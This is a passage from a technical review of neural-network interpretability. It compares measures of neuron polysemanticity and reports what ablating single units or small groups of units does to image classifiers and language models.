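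These are the capacities right after an ablation, before any retraining. Scherlis and colleagues also worked out the best way to allocate capacity in a small network that has to compute a weighted sum of its squared inputs. At the optimum, giving slightly more capacity to any partly represented feature would lower the loss by the same amount. Features that are important enough get a full dimension, and those that matter too little get none.

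Features share dimensions in this model only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, extreme values. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher for features that are rarely active. With N such features of equal importance and D neurons, each feature gets a capacity of D/N. For three features and two neurons that is 2/3, as in the example. The best one-neuron network in this model would give each feature 1/3, but deleting either neuron from the two-neuron network leaves the features with unequal capacities, which depend on the directions of the original arrows. If the kurtosis were below 3, two features would each get a full dimension in the two-neuron network and the third would get nothing.

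However, capacity stays the same when all the arrows rotate together, so it describes the layer as a whole rather than its individual neurons. In the earlier slanted pair, with activations (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2, both neurons are polysemantic, yet both features have a capacity of 1. Deleting one neuron leaves each feature with a capacity of 1/2. If each feature had instead been aligned with its own neuron, the deletion would have left capacities of 1 and 0. Two layers with identical capacities can therefore respond differently to losing a neuron.

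The formula also assumes a particular readout. Two features that lie 60 degrees apart in a two-neuron layer each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, although a different readout could separate them perfectly. Scherlis and colleagues offer an alternative definition that first stretches the space until the arrows are spread evenly in all directions. Under this definition, both features have a capacity of 1. The two definitions agree on the three-feature example because its arrows are already evenly spread. Scherlis and colleagues leave open which definition will be more useful in realistic models.

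### Scores for single neurons

If the features are known, an experimenter can switch them on one at a time and record how a neuron responds. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, did this with artificial data. Let hᵢ(Fⱼ) be neuron i's activation when feature j is present at strength one and all others are absent. Their monosemanticity ratio is

rᵢ = maxⱼ hᵢ(Fⱼ) / (δ + Σⱼ max(0, hᵢ(Fⱼ)))

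The constant δ, 10⁻¹⁰, prevents division by zero when a neuron never fires. The ratio is 1 for a neuron that responds to one feature and 1/m for a neuron that responds equally to m features.

They counted a neuron as monosemantic if its ratio was above 0.999, a cut-off they admit is arbitrary. It is strict, since all the other features together may contribute only about 0.1% of what the strongest one does. In one network with 512 features, four features had neurons that failed the test despite being nearly monosemantic, with ratios between 0.9 and 0.999. But many neurons had a ratio of almost exactly 1, so a somewhat different cut-off would probably have given similar trends. The number of monosemantic neurons also varied widely between networks with the same loss, so a network's loss doesn't indicate how polysemantic its neurons are.

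The sum leaves out negative activations because some activation functions, such as the GELU, give slightly negative outputs when a neuron is inactive. Plettscher wanted to include features that push a neuron's activation down, and so used gradients instead. If gⱼ is the rate at which the neuron's activation changes as feature j increases, the degree of polysemanticity is

P = Σⱼ |gⱼ| / maxⱼ |gⱼ|

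or 0 if all the gradients are zero. This is the reciprocal of the monosemanticity ratio, except that absolute gradients replace positive activations. Plettscher devised it for experiments on pruning, the removal of parts of a trained network.

The thesis also considers two alternatives. One is to count the gradients above some threshold. The other is to turn the gradients into shares, pⱼ = |gⱼ| / Σ|g|, and calculate their entropy:

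H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Entropy is low when one feature dominates and high when many features contribute about equally. In the example layer, a neuron's gradients are simply its weights on the three features, which gives these scores:

| Measure | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients larger than 0.4 | 3 | 2 |
| Gradients larger than 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Monosemanticity ratio | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of polysemanticity | 2 | 2 |
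| Entropy (bits) | 1.5 | 1 |

Moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reverses which neuron looks more polysemantic. Both neurons are perfectly monosemantic by the monosemanticity ratio, because only one feature raises the activation of each. The degree of polysemanticity is 2 for both, although neuron 1 responds to three features and neuron 2 to two. A neuron with one strong feature and ten others at a tenth of its strength would also score 2, so the score isn't a simple count of features.

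Entropy does separate the two neurons, but Plettscher rejected it because neurons with one feature and neurons with none both have zero entropy. The thesis suggests rescaling entropies between the lowest and highest in the network to make them easier to compare, but neuron 2 in the example would then get the minimum score of 0 despite carrying two features equally.

With a non-linear activation function, the gradients depend on the input. Plettscher therefore uses integrated gradients, which average a feature's gradient over 50 steps as its strength rises from 0 to 1 and all other features stay at 0. Because only one feature changes, the result approximately equals the change in the neuron's activation.

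This brings back the problem that gradients were meant to solve. If the example neurons have ReLUs, raising feature 2 alone pushes neuron 1's sum below zero, so its activation stays at zero and the gradient is zero. The same happens with feature 3, and the degree of polysemanticity drops from 2 to 1 for both neuron 1 and neuron 2. Yet if feature 1 were present, adding feature 2 would halve neuron 1's activation. The method detects such suppression only if the neuron is already active when all the features are absent.

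Testing features one at a time also fails for a neuron that responds only to a combination of features. A neuron that computes ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) fires when both features are at full strength but not when either is present alone, so its monosemanticity ratio and degree of polysemanticity are both 0.

### Probing for suspected features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, but a researcher can test for particular ones. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, did so with sparse probes. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use at most k neurons. It predicts that a feature is present when

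b + Σ βᵢhᵢ > 0

where no more than k of the weights βᵢ differ from zero. Training the probe requires text with labels for the feature. Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 features, including the language of a passage and the grammatical role of a word, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

They judged a probe mainly by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it finds):

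F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a probe with k = 1 scores well, a single neuron is enough to detect the feature, but that neuron may also detect other features. For compound words such as "social security", the researchers found many neurons that distinguished the compound almost perfectly from other phrases containing one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three of these neurons from one layer separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because each neuron fired for a mostly different set of unrelated phrases. This is good evidence of superposition in a real model.

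A probe can score higher with more neurons even without superposition, though. For example, a model might represent "living female soccer player" with three monosemantic neurons, one for each property. A 1-sparse probe would then do badly and a 3-sparse probe would do well.

A neuron with high recall but low precision may be polysemantic, or it may carry a broader feature than the labeled one. High precision with low recall suggests a narrower feature, such as French nouns instead of French. But both measures depend on the test data. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations on the raw text. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score much.

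In the three-feature layer, probes can miss superposition entirely if only one feature ever occurs at a time in the data. Each probe then needs only a single neuron to be perfect. Neuron 1 is above ½ for feature 1, and neuron 2 is above ½ for feature 2 and below −½ for feature 3. But when features 2 and 3 occur together, neuron 2 returns to zero and the probes for both features fail.

### Clustering the inputs that activate a neuron

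Probing can only find features that someone thought to test for. Researchers can instead collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and see whether they fall into distinct groups. Judging which inputs are similar is difficult because a photograph or passage contains much that the neuron doesn't respond to.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, in *PURE*, compare how the previous layer produced the activation. For each of the 100 images that most excite unit k, they calculate a score for every unit i in the layer below:

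Rᵢ = hᵢ · ∂hₖ/∂hᵢ

The score is the lower unit's activation multiplied by its influence on unit k. If a unit fires for both dogs and mazes, different lower units should be responsible in each case, so the lists of scores should form two clusters. The researchers tested this on ResNets, a family of image classifiers, and split one unit into a lipstick group and a boar group. They measured how well the images separated by turning them into vectors with a model called CLIP, then subtracting the average distance within groups from the average distance between groups.

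Dreyer and colleagues' method can separate a neuron's features but can't count them, because its clustering algorithm, k-means, always produces as many groups as the user requests. They mostly requested two. K-means would then split even a monosemantic unit into two groups, and only the small distance between the groups would show that the split meant little.

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, lets the number of groups vary. Foote represents each input by the list of its products with the neuron's weights, before the neuron adds them up:

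e = (x₁w₁, x₂w₂, …)

The distance between two inputs is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as vectors. The clustering merges groups until no two are less than 0.5 apart, a threshold Foote chose.

In GPT-2 small, Foote used up to 100 text examples per neuron, each with an activation of at least 75% of the neuron's known maximum. The groups were tighter and farther apart than groups based on the inputs x alone. One neuron had six groups, but two were related because both concerned numbers of events. A lower threshold splits such groups and a higher one merges them, so the count depends on how different we require two features to be. Another neuron's main behaviour outnumbered a second one by almost 50 to 1, so anyone who read only a dozen examples would probably have called the neuron monosemantic.

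The very strongest examples can be even more misleading. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that fires for many unrelated phrases. But in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples came from German words that begin with "Schönhe". Clustering those 20 would have revealed very little of what the neuron does.

Strong positive activations also show only part of what a neuron responds to when its activations can be strongly negative, as in Llama. In the three-feature layer, the inputs that produce the highest activations in neuron 1 contain feature 1, and those that produce the highest activations in neuron 2 contain feature 2. Clustering these inputs would find one group for each neuron and miss feature 3.

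A more recent method clusters descriptions instead of activations. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to describe the text that activates a neuron and split the description into separate conditions. An embedding model turns the conditions into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups them. GPT-4o then revises each group's description to better predict the neuron's activations. The researchers tested the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers per model and found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

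The paper's worked example gives reason to doubt these counts. Neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama ends up with six meanings, all of which concern computer code. Two are about the start of a comment, and two more are about faulty and unfinished code. It is hard to call these unrelated. Another refers to oddly placed double curly brackets, which the method uses to highlight activating words, so GPT-4o probably mistook them for part of the text. One of the original descriptions said that the neuron responds to words such as "calculate" and "compute", but the final list omits this meaning, even though it is the least like the others.

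The revised descriptions for Llama also predicted activations only moderately well, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. So the figures don't refute Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main meaning. That estimate also concerns a larger model and wasn't restricted to the most active neurons.

### Counting sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

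h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training encourages it to use only a few directions for any one input, in the hope that each direction will correspond to a single feature. If it works directly on the layer's neurons, every direction dᵢ has one entry per neuron. A researcher can then count the features tied to neuron j by counting the directions whose jth entry exceeds a threshold.

This method needs no labels, and it counts negative entries as much as positive ones. But the count still depends on the threshold. Even if a perfect autoencoder recovered the three arrows in the example layer, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 would give the same contradictory counts as in the table of scores. The count also depends on the size of the dictionary. Larger dictionaries tend to split a broad feature into several finer ones, as Foote notes, so a neuron's count can rise even if the neuron hasn't changed.

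Many published autoencoders work on the residual stream instead of on neurons. Their directions have no entry for a particular neuron, so this way of counting doesn't apply to them.

### When the common feature is a word

Researchers often take a neuron that fires for unrelated meanings as evidence of superposition. In a language model, though, the inputs may simply share a word. A neuron that fires for a bank that lends money and for the bank of a river may be detecting the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much this matters by comparing four kinds of sentence pairs:

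| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as a lender, twice | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| Different word | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

For each pair, they compared the activations of a feed-forward layer's neurons at the chosen words. If M is the average similarity for one kind of pair, their lexical contribution ratio is

R_lex = (M_same word, different meaning − M_synonyms) / (M_same word, same meaning − M_unrelated words)

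A positive ratio means that sharing a word makes the activations more alike than sharing a meaning does.

The test used 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different senses, from sentences in which people had labelled the senses. Only 251 of the words had a usable synonym. The ratio was positive in all nine models, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, as one would expect if the model gradually separates the senses. In LLaMA-2-70B the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms, and the ratio was 0.45.

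This is strong evidence that shared words inflate measures of overlap between meanings. But R_lex compares whole layers, so it can't be used to estimate how many neurons researchers have wrongly called polysemantic. Ait Hou and Hwa also found that, for neurons a standard score had flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the input pairs that activated them shared a word instead of representing two different concepts. That figure applies only to words with several meanings, and it counts pairs of inputs, not neurons. When they corrected the score for word detectors, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2's layer 6 lost the label, and the average across layers was 10.4%. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because the correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word.

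To find neurons that do distinguish meanings, they used a sense selectivity index:

SSI = |μ_A − μ_B| / σ

Here μ_A and μ_B are a neuron's average activations for two senses of a word, and σ is the pooled standard deviation. Despite its name, this measure has little in common with the class selectivity index, since it has no upper limit and compares only two senses of one word. Fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons scored above 2, the researchers' cut-off for a neuron that separates the senses. Ablating such neurons affected the model's output more than ablating the same number of neurons that didn't separate the senses.

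Sparse autoencoders don't remove the problem. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, between 18% and 36% of the features active for a word responded about equally to both of its senses. In GPT-2, a dictionary four times as large gave nearly the same result. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that these features encode word forms, but that doesn't fit their most striking example well, a GPT-2 feature that failed to separate the senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". The feature fired on 47.5% of all inputs, which is too many for it to be identifying any one of those words.

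## What single-unit ablation does to image classifiers

If a network relied most on its selective units, a researcher could find the important ones by checking what each unit responds to. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more in three kinds of image classifier: small fully connected networks for MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits), 11-layer convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. The paper set off a dispute about whether single units matter much, and much of the dispute arose from how researchers averaged the damage from removing units.

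### Selective units and confusing ones

Morcos and colleagues tested whether ablating more class-selective units raised the loss on test images more. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. On MNIST the correlation was 0.095, and ablating many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, too, selective maps were no more important than unselective ones.

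*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a blog post for a general audience by Morcos and Barrett (2018), put the result more bluntly, saying that "cat neurons", which fire only for cats, are no more important than "confusing" neurons that fire for a seemingly random mix of images. This claim goes further than the experiment, which measured selectivity only for classes. A neuron can have low class selectivity without being confusing, as the fur detector described earlier does. Morcos and colleagues warned in the paper that the result might not hold for features.

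### Networks that memorise are more fragile

In the same paper, Morcos and colleagues also removed units cumulatively to see which networks tolerate damage. They trained some networks on partly or fully shuffled labels, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck. No rule connects a shuffled label to its image, so the network has to memorise it. All the networks reached nearly perfect accuracy on their own training data, but those trained on shuffled labels lost that accuracy sooner as the researchers ablated units in random order. Memorising presumably takes up more of a network's capacity, so removing a random unit is more likely to affect something the network uses.

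Shuffled labels are an extreme case, so the researchers also trained 200 networks with the same architecture on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the initial weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate (the step size in training). The five networks whose accuracy dropped least between training images and new images withstood ablation better than the five whose accuracy dropped most. Across all 200, the networks formed distinct groups rather than a continuous range. The learning rate may have influenced both robustness and accuracy on new images, so the comparison doesn't show that relying less on single units causes a network to generalise better.

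Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST networks with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout. Accuracy hardly fell until the share of ablated units reached the dropout rate, but beyond that, the networks trained on shuffled labels failed quickly. A network can withstand losing 20% of its units by storing just enough copies of what it has memorised, and training does not favour storing more.

Batch normalisation, which rescales a unit's activations to a standard average and spread during training, consistently made convolutional networks more robust to the removal of units. It also made their feature maps less class-selective, though each map carried more information about the classes overall. These experiments all removed many units at once, however, and a network that performs well after random removals may still depend on particular units.

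### A bed detector in an average over 365 classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed that ablating one unit barely affects overall accuracy, but they also measured accuracy on each class separately. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, trained on photographs of 365 kinds of scene from the Places collection. A unit in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

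The test set had 200 images per class, or 73,000 in total, so overall accuracy is the plain average of the 365 class accuracies:

| | Fall in class accuracy | Images lost | Fall in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth hostel | 23 points | 46 | 0.06 points |
| Bedroom | 15 points | 30 | 0.04 points |
| All classes together | | about 146 | 0.2 points |

The two classes account for about half of the net loss, and the rest comes from smaller losses partly offset by a few gains. Overall accuracy would fall by only 100/365, or 0.27 percentage points, even if accuracy on one class dropped from 100% to zero.

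Other units behaved like the bed detector. Ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single ablation lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

The worst of 365 class results will look bad by chance, even for a unit with no speciality, since a single image is worth half a point. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's coordinates at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and then undid the rotation. This removes a direction that mixes many units, and it did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a real unit did. Information about particular classes therefore lines up with single units more than it would by chance.

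Ablating more selective units did more damage to the worst-hit class but less damage to overall accuracy, much as Morcos and colleagues had found. The two groups also measured damage differently in this test, with Morcos and colleagues using loss and Zhou and colleagues using accuracy. If an ablation lowers the probability of the right class from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss on that image rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the answer may still be correct. Averaging over classes is the more important difference, however, and Zhou and colleagues have the stronger argument about what a unit does, because overall accuracy is too coarse to show it.

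They then removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, the first five removals lowered that accuracy by about 28 points and the first ten by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. Some of that gap is expected because the procedure searches for the most damaging units.

Dropout and batch normalisation both reduced the damage to the worst-hit class, which fits the earlier finding that batch normalisation makes units less selective. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the last convolutional layer, information about particular classes spread over its units, and far fewer of them matched a recognisable concept. The layer before it became more specialised, which may have compensated for this, and the network was 2% less accurate.

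Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues later found the same overall pattern in two types of network (*Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, 2020). Deleting a selective unit slightly improved performance, while deleting unselective units made it significantly worse. The selective units still had some use, because networks with both kinds of unit performed better than networks with only one kind.

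### A network with thirty hidden units

In a small enough network, a single unit can ruin even the average. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a classifier for MNIST with 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. It recognised 94.6% of the test digits. They then ablated the first-layer units one at a time, with results that varied enormously:

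| Ablated unit | Fall in overall accuracy | Digits affected |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 points | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each fell by more than 80 points |
| 3 | 25.4 points | accuracy on 5 rose by 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 points | mainly some of the 1s, 6s and 9s |
| 19 | 11.6 points | mainly 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 points | little effect on any digit |

With ten classes, failing completely on one lowers overall accuracy by about 10 points, so the damage is visible in the average, as it isn't with 365 classes. Unit 19 is the most class-specific unit in the table, but removing unit 12, 3 or 20 lowered overall accuracy more. This agrees with Morcos and colleagues. It also shows why "important" needs a qualifier, since unit 19 is nearly indispensable for recognising a 1 but of little use for most other digits.

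Unit 12 looks like a good candidate for a polysemantic unit, but the experiment can't show whether the unit detects several unrelated things or one stroke that 1, 4, 7 and 9 share. Meyes and colleagues favoured a shared feature, because the digits the network got wrong after ablation lay close together on a map that places similar images near each other.

The damage was easier to predict from how much training had changed a unit. Four of the 20 units, including unit 6, could be removed with little damage, and the distribution of their incoming weights had barely changed from its random initialization. In 20 further networks, removing a unit also tended to do more damage if its weights had changed more.

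Meyes and colleagues also ablated pairs of units, and some pairs did more harm than the two single ablations added together. With one pair, the network classified more than half of the 6s correctly after either ablation alone but misclassified them after both, because each unit had compensated for the loss of the other. Gains could also exceed the sum of the single effects. Ablating units 5 and 10 separately raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.1 and 0.5 points, but ablating both raised it by 5.2.

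### Twenty units for a ski resort

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) connected the damage to what the units detect. They studied VGG-16, a larger convolutional network, also trained on Places. They labeled each unit with the visual concept whose image regions overlapped most with the regions where the unit's activation was in its top 1%. They also ablated each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer and ranked them by how much removing each one hurt classification of one class. They used training images for the ranking and separate images to measure the effect of removing groups of units, so a lucky choice of units couldn't inflate the result.

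For ski resorts, the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Balanced accuracy, the score used in this experiment, averages the share of ski resorts the network recognises and the share of other scenes it correctly rejects, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Units removed | Ski resort, balanced accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
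| The 4 most important | 64.0% | |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Balanced accuracy makes the damage look smaller than it is. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, these scores mean it recognised about 63% of ski resorts when intact, 28% without the four units and 7% without the 20. The results for the other classes were similar. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by just 3.6 points.

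Classes share many of their 20 most important units. The lists for all 365 classes have 7,300 places but there are only 512 units, so the average unit is on the list for about 14 classes. A unit can be on several lists without being polysemantic, since a snow detector is useful for many kinds of scene. The ablation also harmed other classes, although overall accuracy fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. A fall of 0.7 points across 365 classes adds up to about 255 points of class accuracy. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of those, so other classes must have lost well over 100 points between them.

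Bau and colleagues also ablated units in image generators, which turn random numbers into pictures. In a generator of church scenes, removing the 20 units that best matched trees cut the area of trees by 53.3% across 10,000 images. The buildings did not change, and the generator filled in walls and windows that the trees had hidden. Nearly half the tree area remained, which suggests that other units can produce trees too.

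### Width and redundancy

Networks with more units tend to have more redundant ones. The MNIST networks in which Morcos and colleagues compared selectivity with importance had 128 units per layer, while the network that lost 44.5 points from one ablation had layers of 20 and 10 units. Width probably explains much of the difference in how ablation affected them, although the networks also differed in other ways.

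In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of width by training the same architectures at between a quarter and four times their usual width. They counted prunable units, whose removal changes few of the network's answers, and redundant units, whose activations are a weighted sum of other units' activations. In nearly all of their comparisons, doubling the width more than doubled the number of at least one kind. When counting prunable units, they treated every position in a feature map as a separate unit, so the count doesn't show how many whole maps a network can do without.

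Redundant units were also common in networks that had memorised random labels, so finding them does not prove that a network has learned anything general.

A redundant unit isn't always safe to remove, either. With the earlier pair of identical units, h1 = h2 = x, the output could instead be 5.5·h1 − 4.5·h2, which still equals x. Fixing h2 at zero then makes the output 5.5x and raises the mean squared error to 6.75. When both weights were 0.5, removing one unit raised the error by only 1/12. The activations are the same in both networks, so no measure of what the units respond to could predict this difference.

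Having many redundant units doesn't protect a network from well-chosen removals. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) ranked the 17,216 feature maps of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, by their Shapley values. Removing the top 10 lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random maps had no effect. They used mean ablation, so the replacement values may have caused some of the drop in accuracy.

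The top 100 maps were mostly in early layers, where they detect general features such as colour and texture. Ghorbani and Zou then excluded the 20% of maps that contributed most to overall accuracy and ranked the rest by their contribution to single classes. When they removed the top 20 for carousels, the network recognised only 8% of carousel images, but accuracy over all classes hardly changed, as in the scene classifiers. Evidently some maps are important for nearly every class and others for only a few, and measuring overall accuracy identifies only the first kind.

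### Comparing units across layers

Amjad and colleagues proposed another explanation for the weak link between selectivity and importance. In their fully connected networks, later layers had more selective units but also more redundant ones. Pooling the layers can then reverse the relationship within each of them, a statistical trap known as Simpson's paradox. Four made-up units are enough to show it:

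| Unit | Layer | Selectivity | Increase in loss when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Early | 0.1 | 4 |
| B | Early | 0.2 | 5 |
| C | Late | 0.7 | 1 |
| D | Late | 0.8 | 2 |

Within each layer, the more selective unit is more important, but across all four units the Spearman correlation between selectivity and importance is −0.6. When Amjad and colleagues ablated units layer by layer, selectivity generally predicted importance in networks with ReLU units.

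This can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer of their convolutional networks separately and found a negative correlation in early layers and none in later ones. Batch normalisation may account for the rest, since Morcos and colleagues used it in those networks by default, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks that had it.

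Redundancy distorts such comparisons. One of Amjad and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks lost all ability to classify only after they ablated about 250 of the 500 units in its last hidden layer, starting with the most informative. But 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy, so most of the 250 would look unimportant if ablated one at a time, however selective they were. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) accordingly attributes the conflicting results in this literature to the reliance on single-unit ablation.

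*End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* describes a more direct test of redundancy, in networks whose units lie on a sheet and tend to resemble their neighbours. In one version, removing 25% of the units from areas where neighbours respond to similar things lowered accuracy from 34.5% to 30.5%. Removing the same number from areas where neighbours respond to different things instead lowered it to 21.1%.

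### Newer vision models

Many recent image models are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied one trained to match images with captions. They traced each neuron's influence through the later attention layers to the output and found it significant for fewer than 2% of images. If ablating such a neuron made the model misclassify half of those images and had no effect elsewhere, accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point. Many of the neurons represented unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars, so removing one might harm two classes but barely change average accuracy.

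*ReMem* (2025) reports something similar to the bed detector in vision transformers. Setting a single neuron in a feed-forward block to zero changed how the model treated certain images. In the last blocks, these were largely images of a particular class, and they closely resembled the pattern that excited the neuron most. The evidence is mostly visual, so it's hard to judge how typical these neurons are.

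Most of the newer experiments remove groups of units. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), ablating the sets of connected units identified for a concept lowered a vision transformer's accuracy by 33.85 points, while ablating the same number of random units lowered it by 0.81. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units impaired face recognition, while suppressing units selective for other categories did not have the same effect. Both results fit the idea that damage is specific to a class or concept, but they don't show how much any one unit contributes.

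In newer models, too, a neuron's selectivity can be a misleading guide to its effect on the output. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) studied how speckle, a grainy noise common in radar images, affects a transformer that reconstructs hidden parts of images. The researchers found 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle. They restored these neurons' activations instead of ablating them, but the reconstructions did not improve.

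The number of units a model can lose also varies between its parts. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) describes tests on InstructBLIP, which answers questions about images. For pictures of dogs, the researchers had to mask 20,000 of the 239,616 neurons in its vision encoder, about 8%, to lower the match between image and answer by 31%. Masking 70 of the 9,216 neurons in the module that passes visual information to the language model did almost as much damage.

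## How much a language model's performance depends on a few neurons

Researchers usually measure damage to a language model by its perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the average loss per token. A model would have a perplexity of 10 if it always split its probability equally among ten tokens, one of which was correct. Splitting it equally among all the tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 128,000, and a model can only do worse than that by assigning high probability to wrong tokens.

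Ablating a randomly chosen neuron barely changes a language model's perplexity, but many models have a few neurons, or even a single weight, whose removal raises perplexity into the thousands or millions.

### Random neurons and top-ranked ones

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of removing random neurons from three small models with gated feed-forward layers. In these layers, a hidden unit's activation is h = a(g)·u, where the gate projection computes g and the up-projection computes u. The down-projection then turns the activations into the layer's output. Qin and colleagues set u to zero for randomly chosen units, which also makes h zero, so this is an ordinary zero ablation. The table gives the average perplexity over 100 random draws.

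| Model | Intact | 10 units | 100 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 18.16 | 18.18 | 18.37 | 20.52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.92 | 17.92 | 18.31 | 112.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.47 | 13.47 | 13.79 | 24.68 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, removing ten random units together raised the loss by only about 0.0001. The average for removing 1,000 units is misleading because the standard deviation of perplexity across random draws was 191, larger than the average. Perplexity rarely falls much below the intact model's value, so a spread that wide means that a minority of the draws caused most of the increase. Those draws presumably included units that matter far more than the rest.

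To find such units, Qin and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of a 30-token passage 100 times and ranked the units by the average absolute change in their activation. Masking the ten highest-ranked hidden units of Llama-3.2-1B raised perplexity to 73.6. The increase in loss was roughly ten thousand times that from masking ten random units. Masking 90 more raised perplexity only to 77.6. Qin and colleagues call this degradation mild, though only by comparison with what follows. They also report the same figures for random masking in the gate projection, so one of the two tables must be mislabelled.

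### Sudden collapse

Qin and colleagues then ranked the neurons of 21 whole models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and masked them in order until perplexity rose at least tenfold. This took 3 to 45 neurons, with a median of 5. In Llama-3.3-70B, masking seven neurons raised perplexity from 5.41 to about 3.9 million, thirty times the perplexity of giving every token equal probability.

A tenfold rise is a low threshold for collapse, and not every model went far beyond it. Qwen2.5-32B, which needed 45 neurons, only went from 7.4 to 101. When Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold rise instead, their search had still not succeeded after 1,000 neurons.

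In most models, performance dropped suddenly as more neurons were masked. Qin and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France and masked its three critical neurons one after another. The model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one neuron masked and 0.46 with two. With all three masked, the probability was 0.000005, and 30,697 other tokens ranked higher. Masking the second neuron raised the loss on "Paris" by about 0.5, and masking the third raised it by more than 11, so the sudden drop is not an effect of the probability scale.

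The order of removal doesn't explain the jump either. For two models with four critical neurons each, Qin and colleagues measured perplexity for every possible subset:

| Masked neurons | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

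This resembles the earlier pair of backup units, but with four units instead of two. Qin and colleagues conclude that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which the remaining neurons can partly compensate for the removed ones until all of them have been removed.

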